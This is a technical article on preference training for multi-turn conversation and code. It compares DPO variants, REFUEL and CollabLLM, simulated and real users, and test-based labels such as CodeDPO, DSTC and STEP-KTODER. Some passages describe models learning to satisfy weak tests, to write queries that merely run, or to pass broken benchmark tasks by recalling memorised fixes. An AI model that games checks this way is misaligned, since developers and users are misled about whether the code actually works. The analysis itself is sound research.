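Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the regression. $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy reaches a history and how often the model in training does, and $C_y$ is the same ratio for replies. If the model never asks about allergies, these ratios are infinite for a policy that does ask, so the guarantee gives no useful bound. Training on the model's own conversations fixes the mismatch in histories but doesn't reveal strategies that the model never tries.

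### REFUEL against four versions of DPO

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user and Llama-3-8B was the model being trained. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B on 500 test prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The DPO versions differ in where the history comes from, who wrote the two replies, and whether the label depends on anything after the next reply. In every version, the reward model determined which reply was labeled as chosen.

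| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, all recorded | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 |
| DPO, last turn, recorded history, new replies | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| DPO, last turn, own history, new replies | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| DPO, any turn, recorded history, new replies and endings | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
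| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |

DPO on fully recorded data made the model worse than the original from the second turn on. Replacing the recorded replies with the model's own produced most of the average improvement, but that gain was already 5 points at turn 1, so much of it is unrelated to multi-turn drift. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the histories. Using the model's own histories added 0.6 points at turn 1, then 1.2, 1.4, 3.4 and 3.6 at later turns, which is the pattern expected from covariate shift. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the steady rise is more persuasive than any single difference.

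REFUEL beats every DPO version from turn 3 onwards, but it changes the histories, the labels and the loss together. A fairer comparison is with REBEL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that uses the same squared loss. REBEL averaged 54.2% both when it trained only on the last turns of its own histories and when it looked ahead from recorded histories. REFUEL, which uses its own histories and looks ahead, averaged 56.6%. Each therefore seems to add about 2.4 points when the other is already in place. No DPO version combined the two.

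The 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL also beat Llama-3.1-70B at turns 4 and 5, though it lost clearly at turns 1 and 2. But Llama-3.1-70B also simulated the user in both training and testing. The results therefore show that REFUEL handles long conversations with that model, which may differ from conversations with people.

A second experiment took human-written questions in order from recorded dialogues. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue data, and the best REBEL version won 80.2%. The questions stayed the same whatever the model answered, so the experiment tests how a model handles its own earlier replies but not how it handles a user's reaction to them.

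Generating whole conversations for every update takes a lot of compute. *DRIFT* describes a choice between online reinforcement learning, which takes too much compute to be practical, and offline fine-tuning, which suffers from distribution shift and collapse. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* trains a model to estimate $Q$ and uses its estimates as the reward in a series of single-turn problems.

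### CollabLLM rewards a reply for what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep the DPO loss and change the labels. Their Multiturn-aware Reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow it, which makes it an estimate of $Q$. The score of a conversation is

$$R = S(\text{result}, \text{goal}) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

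The first term measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises long conversations, and the third is an LLM judge's rating of qualities such as engagement. To save computation, the researchers simulate at most two further turns and average over three simulated futures for each reply. On document writing, the reward that included these simulated turns did better than every reward they tried that was based only on the immediate reply.

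GPT-4o-mini played the user. Its prompt contained the user's goal and instructions to make vague requests at first, minimise effort and sometimes make mistakes. For the offline data, GPT-4o wrote several replies at each turn. The highest-scoring reply became the chosen one, lower-scoring replies became the rejected ones, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Offline DPO trained Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs. Online DPO then trained the resulting model further on conversations in which it wrote the replies itself.

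The table gives the task score first and the judge's interactivity rating second. For documents, the task score is BLEU, which measures similarity to the simulated user's target article. For code and mathematics, it is the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Documents | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 / 46 | 9.3 / 22 | 11.0 / 44 |
| Same model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 / 62 | 11.0 / 34 | 12.5 / 46 |
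| Offline DPO | 36.4 / 82 | 12.3 / 47 | 15.5 / 50 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 / 92 | 13.0 / 52 | 16.5 / 60 |
| PPO | 38.5 / 78 | 14.0 / 41 | 13.0 / 52 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO in all six comparisons, but task scores rose by at most one point, or two more correct answers on 200 mathematics problems. The gains in interactivity, which was part of the reward, are larger. The online model also had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on its own conversation histories. PPO did better than online DPO on documents and code but worse on mathematics.

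The model trained with online DPO on coding conversations also asked more questions in other settings. On a set of ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 16% for the original Llama. On clear questions, it answered directly 72% of the time, down from 90%, which suggests that rewarding a model for asking questions can also lead it to ask unnecessary ones.

In the study with real users, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Of its users, 56.9% rated the finished document very good, against 39.3% for the original Llama. Ratings of the original Llama fell between turns 6 and 9, while CollabLLM's rose. Some users still complained that CollabLLM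 asked for information they had already given.

This is good evidence that the trained model was more useful in live conversations, but weaker evidence for any particular cause, because the study compared it only with the original Llama, with and without a prompt to ask questions. The study did not include a model trained on single-turn preferences or compare online with offline training. CollabLLM's offline data also came from GPT-4o, so part of the improvement may come from learning from a stronger model.

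### Rejected replies have to be worse

CollabLLM's DPO data label the lower-scoring reply as rejected even when it is good, so DPO treats it the same way as a mistake. In the document data, the chosen replies had an average reward of 0.31 and the rejected ones 0.25.

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop study, examined this in a grid world and in a racing task where a model and another driver share control. It found that DPO and a similar method, contrastive preference optimization, can make the model worse without valid negatives (rejected examples that really are bad). Both methods also had difficulty recovering several different ways of behaving from the pre-trained model. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate good examples made GRPO more robust in some of the tasks. Grid worlds and racing are far from dialogue,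 but valid negatives are at least as hard to find in dialogue, since a conversation can usually continue well in more than one way.

### Labels from people and from logs

The most direct way to get multi-turn labels is to ask people who took part in the conversations, but this is slow and expensive. Participants in the CollabLLM study earned $10 per conversation and took 28.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 10,000 pairs of whole conversations would cost $200,000 and take about 9,500 hours.

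Agreement between raters is harder to measure for live conversations than for summaries, because two users hardly ever have the same conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had three people attempt each of 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. Each person took their own route through the task, so their ratings could differ because of the conversation as well as because of taste. The design favours covering a wide range of tasks over measuring agreement precisely on each one. People who read a finished transcript can all rate the same conversation, but they are not the user who needed help.

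Logs of real use contain far more conversations, at little extra cost. But a log normally contains only one reply to each conversation history, so it provides no preference pairs. A user's complaint or thanks is a rating of that single reply, which suits KTO better than DPO. A user who doesn't respond may have been satisfied or may have given up. Logs can also contain personal information.

Some logs record an outcome, such as whether a booking was changed. Zhou and colleagues used tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that checks such outcomes automatically by comparing the final database state with the expected one. Users judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check can't distinguish a failed task from a correct refusal, and τ-bench has known errors in its tasks. Even so, users and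 the check disagree too often for a developer to treat a recorded outcome as a measure of user satisfaction.

### How far do simulated users differ from people?

Simulated users make it practical to generate the many continuations that methods such as REFUEL and CollabLLM need. In 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between the behaviour of simulated users and that of people as scarce. Two studies from 2026 provide much better evidence of how they compare.

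Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the τ-bench tasks. The table shows how often some features appeared in messages from people and from GPT-4o playing a customer.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tend to supply all the details at once and tolerate mistakes. Simulated users also rate the agent generously, with GPT-5.1 giving it higher marks than people did for seeming human and for whether the user would want to use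 it again.

Faults like these would distort preference labels. If a simulated guest mentions the nut allergy in the first message, asking about allergies doesn't improve the result, so DPO won't train the model to ask. A prompt can make the simulated user volunteer less, as CollabLLM's does, but it is hard to make the user realistic by prompting. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

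In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter for training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot logs. The second and third columns show LLM judges' ratings out of 100. The last column comes from a study in which 283 people used pairs of assistants for writing tasks.

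| Simulated user in training | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Win rate over untrained model, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Role-playing with varied personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real logs | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would find the two assistants equally good, each 20 points better than the original, but one of them was no better than the original with people. In simulation, the difference also grew with the number of turns, because the fine-tuned user's later messages were harder to handle. Using a larger model for the simulated user brought a significant improvement when that model was fine-tuned, but not when it was role-playing.

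The study trained with GRPO, so its result is relevant to DPO only because DPO would learn from the same simulated conversations, and nothing in DPO's loss would correct for an unrealistic user. REFUEL and CollabLLM also used general-purpose models to play the user, yet CollabLLM did improve real conversations. The two studies used different models and rewards, and only CollabLLM started from conversations written by GPT-4o, which could explain the different outcomes.

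Fine-tuning on logs is not a general solution either. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, below most of the general models in their main comparison. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was also trained on WildChat. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak instruction-following, which matters more than in free conversation when the user has to keep to a particular booking and its constraints. A simulator probably has to be checked against people for each kind of task.

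### What a convincing test would need

No controlled experiment has yet compared DPO on recorded histories with DPO on the model's own histories in conversations with people. Both versions would need to start from the same model and train on the same number of pairs, with newly sampled replies and labels based on the same number of future turns. The REFUEL and CollabLLM experiments each lack at least one of these controls.

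Each participant should complete a whole conversation with each version. Suh and colleagues instead showed people two replies at every turn and continued from the one they preferred. This produces useful turn-level pairs, but each assistant then has to continue from some of the other's replies, which hides part of the shift. They also used WildBench, a benchmark that asks for the last reply to a recorded conversation. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the original 68.4% of the time on WildBench, ten points more than in the test with people, though the tasks and judges also differed.

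A study needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference rate of 55% from 50%. With two conversations per comparison, that would cost about $15,600 at CollabLLM's rate of pay, which many research groups could afford. The study should report results by turn, since a small average difference could hide a larger one late in the conversation.

Simulated users could still do the first round of comparisons, as long as the models did not train with them. Zhou and colleagues recommend then having people do a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard cases from every domain, and reporting whether the ranking of the models stays the same. They also advise keeping the human conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to test it.

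## Can test results serve as preference labels for code?

Test results can serve as preference labels for code, and they are often the best labels a developer can get. A computer can test thousands of programs cheaply, the results are the same each time, and no simulated user is needed. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and sometimes checks those incorrectly, so some labels will be wrong.

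### From test runs to preference pairs

A developer gives the model a programming task, samples several programs, runs each one against a set of tests, and pairs a program that passes with one that fails. Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes three programs:

- Program 1 sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers if the length is even. It is correct.
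- Program 2 sorts the list but returns the lower of the two middle numbers if the length is even.
- Program 3 returns the number halfway along the list without sorting it first.

The table shows how they do on three tests. The third test is wrong because the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5.

| | Test 1: 3, 1, 2 → 2 | Test 2: 1, 2, 3, 4 → 2.5 | Test 3: 1, 2, 3, 4 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | fail |
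| Program 2 | pass | fail | fail |
| Program 3 | fail | fail | pass |

Only Program 1 passes both Tests 1 and 2, so it becomes the chosen answer, and either of the other two can be the rejected one.

DPO needs both a passing and a failing program for the same task. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, eight samples include a correct program only 34% of the time, so the hardest tasks produce few pairs. Tasks that the model nearly always solves also produce few pairs. KTO can still use the unpaired programs because it learns from single answers. Because a program gets the same verdict every time, test results give DPO labels with no uncertainty, so nothing in the labels limits how far it widens the margin between passing and failing programs.

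### Weak tests and bad tests

Test 1 is weak because it passes Program 2, which is wrong. With that test alone, DPO could train the model to prefer Program 2 to Program 3. Test 3 is bad because it rejects Program 1, which is correct, so DPO with only Test 3 would train the model to prefer Program 3 to Program 1.

An incorrect program can pass a weak test suite. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems, and HumanEval+ uses the same problems with many more tests. The best model in *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) passed the HumanEval tests on 83.5% of the problems but the HumanEval+ tests on 76.2%, so 12 of the 137 programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite.

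*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured how running only part of a test suite affects picking the best of many programs after training. Errors from partial testing would also affect preference labels. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the most common program among those that passed the first test was correct 76% of the time. This rose to 86% with ten tests and 90% with the whole suite. The whole suite also defined what counted as correct, so the experiment could not detect gaps in the suite itself.

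Weak and bad tests affect preference pairs differently. Suppose the tests pass 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, and a developer pairs a random program that passes with a random one that fails.

| Chosen program, rejected program | If half of all programs are correct | If 5% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong | 73% | 19% |
| Correct, correct | 9% | 0.1% |
| Wrong, wrong | 16% | 80% |
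| Wrong, correct | 2% | 0.5% |

Pairs in the wrong order are rare in both cases. The bigger problem is that on hard tasks four pairs in five compare two wrong programs. Such a pair may still be useful if the chosen program is closer to a solution, but it may teach the model to satisfy weak tests. These errors are systematic, so sampling more programs will not average them out.

### Faults in curated benchmarks

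Professionally maintained tests have these faults too. In SWE-bench, a model is given a code repository and a description of a real software issue, and must write a change that resolves it. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which was meant to fix problems in the original benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the 138 of 500 problems (27.6%) that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

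That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models were failing, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the rest. But if a developer made training pairs from tests like these, the problems OpenAI chose would supply many of the rejected examples.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. An overly strict test might call a function by a name that the task description never mentions.

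The best models' score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones, possibly from memory. In the earlier audit, every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix for some problems. Preference labels from a test that accepts little besides the original fix would reward a model for recalling that fix.

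Both benchmarks are for evaluating models, and neither audit examined training data. But developers often generate the tests used for training automatically, with less checking than these benchmarks received.

### CodeDPO ranks programs and tests together

Many tasks come without any tests. Zhang and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, write both the programs and the tests, so either could be wrong. Their method, CodeDPO, gives every program and every test a score of 1 and then updates the scores in rounds. A test gains when high-scoring programs pass it, and a program gains when it passes high-scoring tests:

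$$\text{test} \leftarrow (1-d)\,\text{test} + d \sum \text{scores of programs that pass it}$$

$$\text{program} \leftarrow (1-d)\,\text{program} + d \sum \text{scores of tests it passes}$$

The damping factor $d$ sets how much each round changes the scores. The paper's worked example has the same pattern of passes and failures as the median programs above and uses $d$ = 0.5. In the first round, Test 1 rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 because two programs pass it, and the other tests stay at 1. Program 1 then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.75.

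| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Test 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Test 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Program 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.69 |
| Program 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Program 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Programs 2 and 3 each pass one test, so counting passes would rank them equally. The mutual ranking puts Program 2 ahead because another program also passes the test that Program 2 passes. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to each program's score, so it doesn't change the order.

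However, the ranking depends on agreement, and programs from the same model can agree on a mistake. Suppose the model had written five programs, three of them identical to Program 3. With the settings used in the experiments, 10 rounds and $d$ at 0.85, the three wrong copies raise the score of the wrong Test 3, which in turn raises their own scores, and they end up ranked above Program 1. Counting passes would have kept Program 1 on top, because it passes two tests and each wrong copy passes only one.

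Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 programs and 15 tests for each HumanEval problem and compared several rankings with the results of the real tests. The mutual ranking matched those results more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for counting passes and 0.61 for accepting only programs that pass every generated test.

They then built 93,000 preference pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed, for about $80 in total. The table gives the percentage of problems that DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, a small model, solved after training on data made in different ways.

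| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 28.7 |
| DPO, random pairs | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| DPO, pass every test or fail | 34.8 | 29.9 |
| DPO, most and fewest tests passed | 37.2 | 31.1 |
| DPO, mutual ranking | 42.1 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the top-ranked programs | 39.0 | 35.4 |

Better labels produced a better model, and random labels substantially hurt performance. But fine-tuning on only the top-ranked programs, which a stronger model had written, accounted for 7.5 of the 10.6 points gained on HumanEval. Comparing good programs with bad ones added only about 3 points. CodeDPO's loss also includes a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen program.

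MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B, a larger model that had already been fine-tuned, rose from 73.2% to 83.5% on HumanEval. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science tasks, its average rose only from 42.9% to 43.7%, and its results got worse for three of the seven libraries.

### DSTC puts the test inside the answer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, also used model-written programs and tests, but theirs came from the model being trained. They had reason to distrust its tests, because when they used a much larger model to check an existing dataset that relied on self-written tests, only 48% of the programs were correct.

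DSTC runs every program against every test and makes four choices. Applied to the median example, they are:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests (Program 1).
2. The chosen test is the hardest test it passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass (Test 2).
3. The rejected test is the easiest test that at least one program fails (Test 1).
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail the rejected test (Program 3).

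DSTC then joins each program to its test with a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the test. The model is trained to prefer "Program 1 with Test 2" to "Program 3 with Test 1". The label is true in a narrow sense because the first program passes its test and the second fails its own, whether the fault is in the program or the test. But if the rejected test is bad and the rejected program is correct, DPO can still make the correct program less likely, because its tokens are part of the rejected answer.

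Liu and colleagues checked the programs in their pairs with tests from DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They report how often the chosen program was correct, how often the rejected program was correct, and how often only the chosen program was correct. From these figures, readers can calculate how often both programs were correct, both were wrong, or only the rejected program was correct.

| Chosen program, rejected program | Simpler pairing | DSTC |
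|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Correct, correct | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Wrong, wrong | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Wrong, correct | 4.2% | 1.7% |

DSTC more than halved the share of preference pairs in the wrong order, but nearly half its pairs still compared two incorrect programs. These shares are estimates because the tests used to check the programs also came from a language model.

The gains in coding ability were small. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct solved 72.0% of HumanEval before training, 70.1% after ordinary DPO and 74.4% after DPO with DSTC. On HumanEval+, it solved 62.2%, 62.2% and 66.5%. Ordinary DPO did slightly better than DSTC on MBPP, at 76.9% against 76.4%. DSTC most clearly helped KTO, which lowered the HumanEval score to 62.8% on ordinary pairs but raised it to 73.8% with DSTC.

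CodeDPO and DSTC, both from 2024, tested models of 1.3 to 33 billion parameters. Their gains may not carry over to current models. Stronger models write better tests, but they also make fewer of the simple mistakes that such tests catch.

### When only one line is wrong

Programs 1 and 2 are almost the same, differing only in how they handle lists of even length, but DPO compares them as whole answers. DPO can widen the margin while making the chosen answer less likely, an effect that Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement in 2024. Two programs that differ in one line are especially prone to it.

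When a correct and a faulty program differ in only one line, the tokens before that line are the same and have the same context, so they cancel exactly in the loss. At the differing line, DPO favours the correct version, as intended. The tokens after it are also the same, but their contexts differ slightly, so DPO trains the model to make them more likely after the correct line and less likely after the faulty one. These two changes can conflict, because the contexts are so similar that a change in the model usually affects both.

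Suppose the next shared token has a probability of 0.95 after the correct line, where the model is on familiar ground, and 0.80 after the wrong line. A change that divides the token's odds by 2.7 in both contexts has this effect:

| Context | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the correct line | 0.95 | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| After the wrong line | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

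The rejected program's probability falls more than the chosen one's, so the margin widens and the DPO loss decreases, even though the token was right in both programs. Over 20 such tokens, this part of the chosen program becomes about one-fifth as likely as it was. The gain at the single differing line may not make up for that drop. The lost probability moves to other programs, and most possible programs are wrong.

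Tao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CodeLutra*, report a severe case. They trained Llama-3-8B to write database queries and data-science code, starting from a version with no fine-tuning for either task. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as a reference query. The model wrote ten answers to each question, and correct answers were paired with incorrect ones. When the probability of both correct and rejected code fell under DPO, they added a second term to the loss:

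$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This term directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen program. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Spider, a set of database questions, and on DS-1000.

| Training | Spider | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 67.9 | 30.0 |
| DPO alone | 17.2 | 12.4 |
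| DPO with the added term | 76.6 | 48.6 |

DPO alone made the model far worse than no training. This fits mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, in which a similar term helped a lightly fine-tuned model but slightly hurt a well-trained one. Displacement can be less harmful than this, since plain DPO lowered none of StarCoder2's benchmark scores by more than two points.

Tao and colleagues also tried a much cruder label that counted a query as good if it ran without an error. On BIRD, a harder set of database questions, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 30.9%, compared with 43.1% when they labeled queries by checking their results. The share of queries that ran rose from 59.8% to 89.7%, so the model mostly learned to write queries that run.

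Another solution is to concentrate the DPO loss on part of the code, as two methods from 2025 do. Focused-DPO concentrates it on stretches where errors are likely. Target-DPO takes its pairs from debugging records, where a later version fixes an earlier one, and concentrates the loss on the tokens that changed. Both reduce the influence of code that both responses in a pair share, where the displacement described above arises.

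### Testing each function separately

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, published in August, label individual functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). Their method, STEP-KTODER, builds on KTO and prepares the data in four steps:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model rewrites a reference solution as several functions. The researchers keep the new version only if it passes the original tests.
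2. The same model proposes test inputs for each function, and running the reference function supplies the expected outputs.
3. The model under training receives the program with the function bodies removed and fills them in eight times.
4. The original tests label each whole program. The new tests label each function, which the researchers insert into the reference program so that mistakes elsewhere do not affect the result.

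For each problem, they keep at most one passing and one failing program. About 83% of the testable functions had at least one valid test.

The loss has a term for the whole program and a term for the functions. Write $r$ for the log-ratio of the whole program and $r_i$ for the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens in function $i$. KTO compares each with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The value of a function is

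$$v_i = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(r_i - z_0)\big) & \text{if it passes its tests}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_i)\big) & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

and the value $v$ of the program has the same form, with $r$ in place of $r_i$ and its own reference point. With the default weights, the loss for a program of $n$ functions is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - v) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - v_i)$$

where the sum leaves out functions without a valid test.

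When a program with four functions fails because only the last is wrong, ordinary KTO lowers the likelihood of all four equally. The function term in STEP-KTODER raises the first three and lowers the last, but because of the factor $1/n$, it is only a quarter as strong as the program term at the start of training. The three correct functions therefore still become less likely, though at three-fifths the rate of the faulty one.

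The function labels do identify real faults. Nechnech and colleagues repaired 74.9% of the failing programs by replacing the functions that had failed their tests with the reference versions. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%. The generated tests also caught 92.6% of small errors that the researchers deliberately inserted.

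### Passing programs with a failing function

Some programs pass the original tests even though one of their functions fails its own tests. The training data for the 3-billion-parameter model contained 1,397 such cases. In one, a task-scheduling program could return too few time slots for certain inputs, which the original tests didn't cover. Ordinary DPO or KTO would treat the whole program as good, while the function's label marks the fault.

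These cases seem to provide most of the benefit. Nechnech and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model without the conflicting labels. On BigCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult practical tasks, it then scored 0.115, the same as with ordinary KTO, compared with 0.128 when the labels were included. Extra tests for whole programs might have exposed some of the same faults, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

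Function tests can also miss errors. For a task about matching pairs of shoes, the only valid test of the main function used an empty list, so a wrong program received good labels for all its functions. Training on function labels alone gave a score of 0.100, below ordinary KTO, so these labels cannot replace a test of the whole program.

Nechnech and colleagues also tried replacing the function tests' results with an LLM judge's predictions. They gave GPT-5.4 mini each function and its tests and asked it to predict whether the function would pass. It was right about 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed. The training data had about 2.5 passing functions for every failing one, so if the same error rates held there, more than half of the judge's "fail" labels would have been wrong.

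The model trained on the judge's labels scored 0.095 on BigCodeBench Hard, slightly below the 0.101 it scored before any preference training. Orlanski and colleagues found that their reward models gave high ranks to programs with small bugs that ordinary tests catch.

### How large are the gains?

Nechnech and colleagues report relative improvements over KTO of 11.5%, 11.3% and 4.9% on BigCodeBench Hard for three models, but the scores are very low. The table gives the absolute scores, with the number of tasks solved out of 148 in brackets. The two smaller models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the largest is DeepSeek-Coder.

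| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 (8) | 0.101 (15) | 0.108 (16) |
| DPO | 0.054 (8) | 0.115 (17) | 0.115 (17) |
| Target-DPO | 0.068 (10) | 0.108 (16) | 0.108 (16) |
| KTO | 0.061 (9) | 0.115 (17) | 0.122 (18) |
| STEP-KTODER | 0.068 (10) | 0.128 (19) | 0.128 (19) |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the gains over KTO were one, two and one tasks, with scores rising from 0.052 to 0.056, from 0.116 to 0.127 and from 0.127 to 0.131. The two methods were nearly level on easier benchmarks.

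The 3-billion-parameter result is firmer than the others because STEP-KTODER beat KTO on both hard benchmarks in all three training runs, each with a different random seed. On BigCodeBench Hard, STEP-KTODER averaged 0.128 and KTO 0.113, a difference of about two tasks out of 148. The repeated runs rule out a lucky training run, but they all used the same tasks, and a different set could easily change such a small lead.

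The comparison with Target-DPO is less controlled because Target-DPO was trained on its own 59,000 pairs, while STEP-KTODER was trained on at most 11,440 programs, most of them written by the model itself or adapted from reference solutions. STEP-KTODER also works only for code that divides into testable functions, so its training data left out the hardest competition problems.

### What passing code can still lack

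A fourth median program might sort the user's own list instead of a copy. It would return the right number and pass Tests 1 and 2, but the user's data would lose its original order. A fifth might accept the list as text and execute that text as code, which could let an attacker run commands on the machine. A test that checks only the returned number misses both faults. If such tests determine the preference labels, both programs tie with Program 1, and the insecure one can rank above a safe program with a small bug.

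Zhang and colleagues note that CodeDPO does not yet cover readability or security. They suggest measuring readability through comments, consistent naming and style rules, and finding insecure code with software that scans for known weaknesses. A developer could apply such tools to programs that already pass their tests and build a second set of preference pairs from the results.

CodeDPO built preference pairs for speed by timing programs on trusted tests and pairing fast ones with slow ones. The trained models' code ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast. But security scanners and style rules would have weak and bad checks of their own. For instance, a rule that rewards comments may only teach a model to write more of them.

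Judging whether code fits the request is harder to automate. A user who asks for a one-line fix may not want the whole file rewritten, even if every test still passes, and a user who asks for a quick script may not want a general-purpose library. CodeDPO, DSTC and STEP-KTODER all leave fit out of their labels, and users' judgments of it are as hard to collect for code as for conversation.

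## Does DPO match reinforcement learning on coding tasks?

DPO did worse than reinforcement learning in a 2024 comparison on programming contests. It is still unclear whether DPO can match reinforcement learning for agents that fix software over dozens of steps. The best results from DPO-style training are close to some reinforcement-learning results and well below others, but the systems differ in too many ways to tell from the scores which training method is better.

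### Answers that appear in no pair

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) first argue on theoretical grounds that any policy PPO finds from a set of preferences also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minima PPO would never reach. Their example has three possible answers and one preference pair, in which A beats B.

| Probability of | A | B | C |
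|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A policy that also minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the policy gives A the probability $a$ and B the probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, no matter how the remaining probability is split between A and C. A policy trained with PPO can't give C any probability, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives.

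The example relies on the reference model giving C a probability of zero. Language models give every possible answer some probability, and DPO's derivation assumes that they do. If the reference model gave C a probability of 0.001 and the reward model scored C 0.84 above A, PPO would arrive at the same bad policy (at a beta of 0.1). The data contain nothing about C that would correct that score.

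PPO samples answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO's loss is computed only on the answers in the preference pairs. In a toy test with eight prompts and eight answers, one answer was missing from the data, and DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

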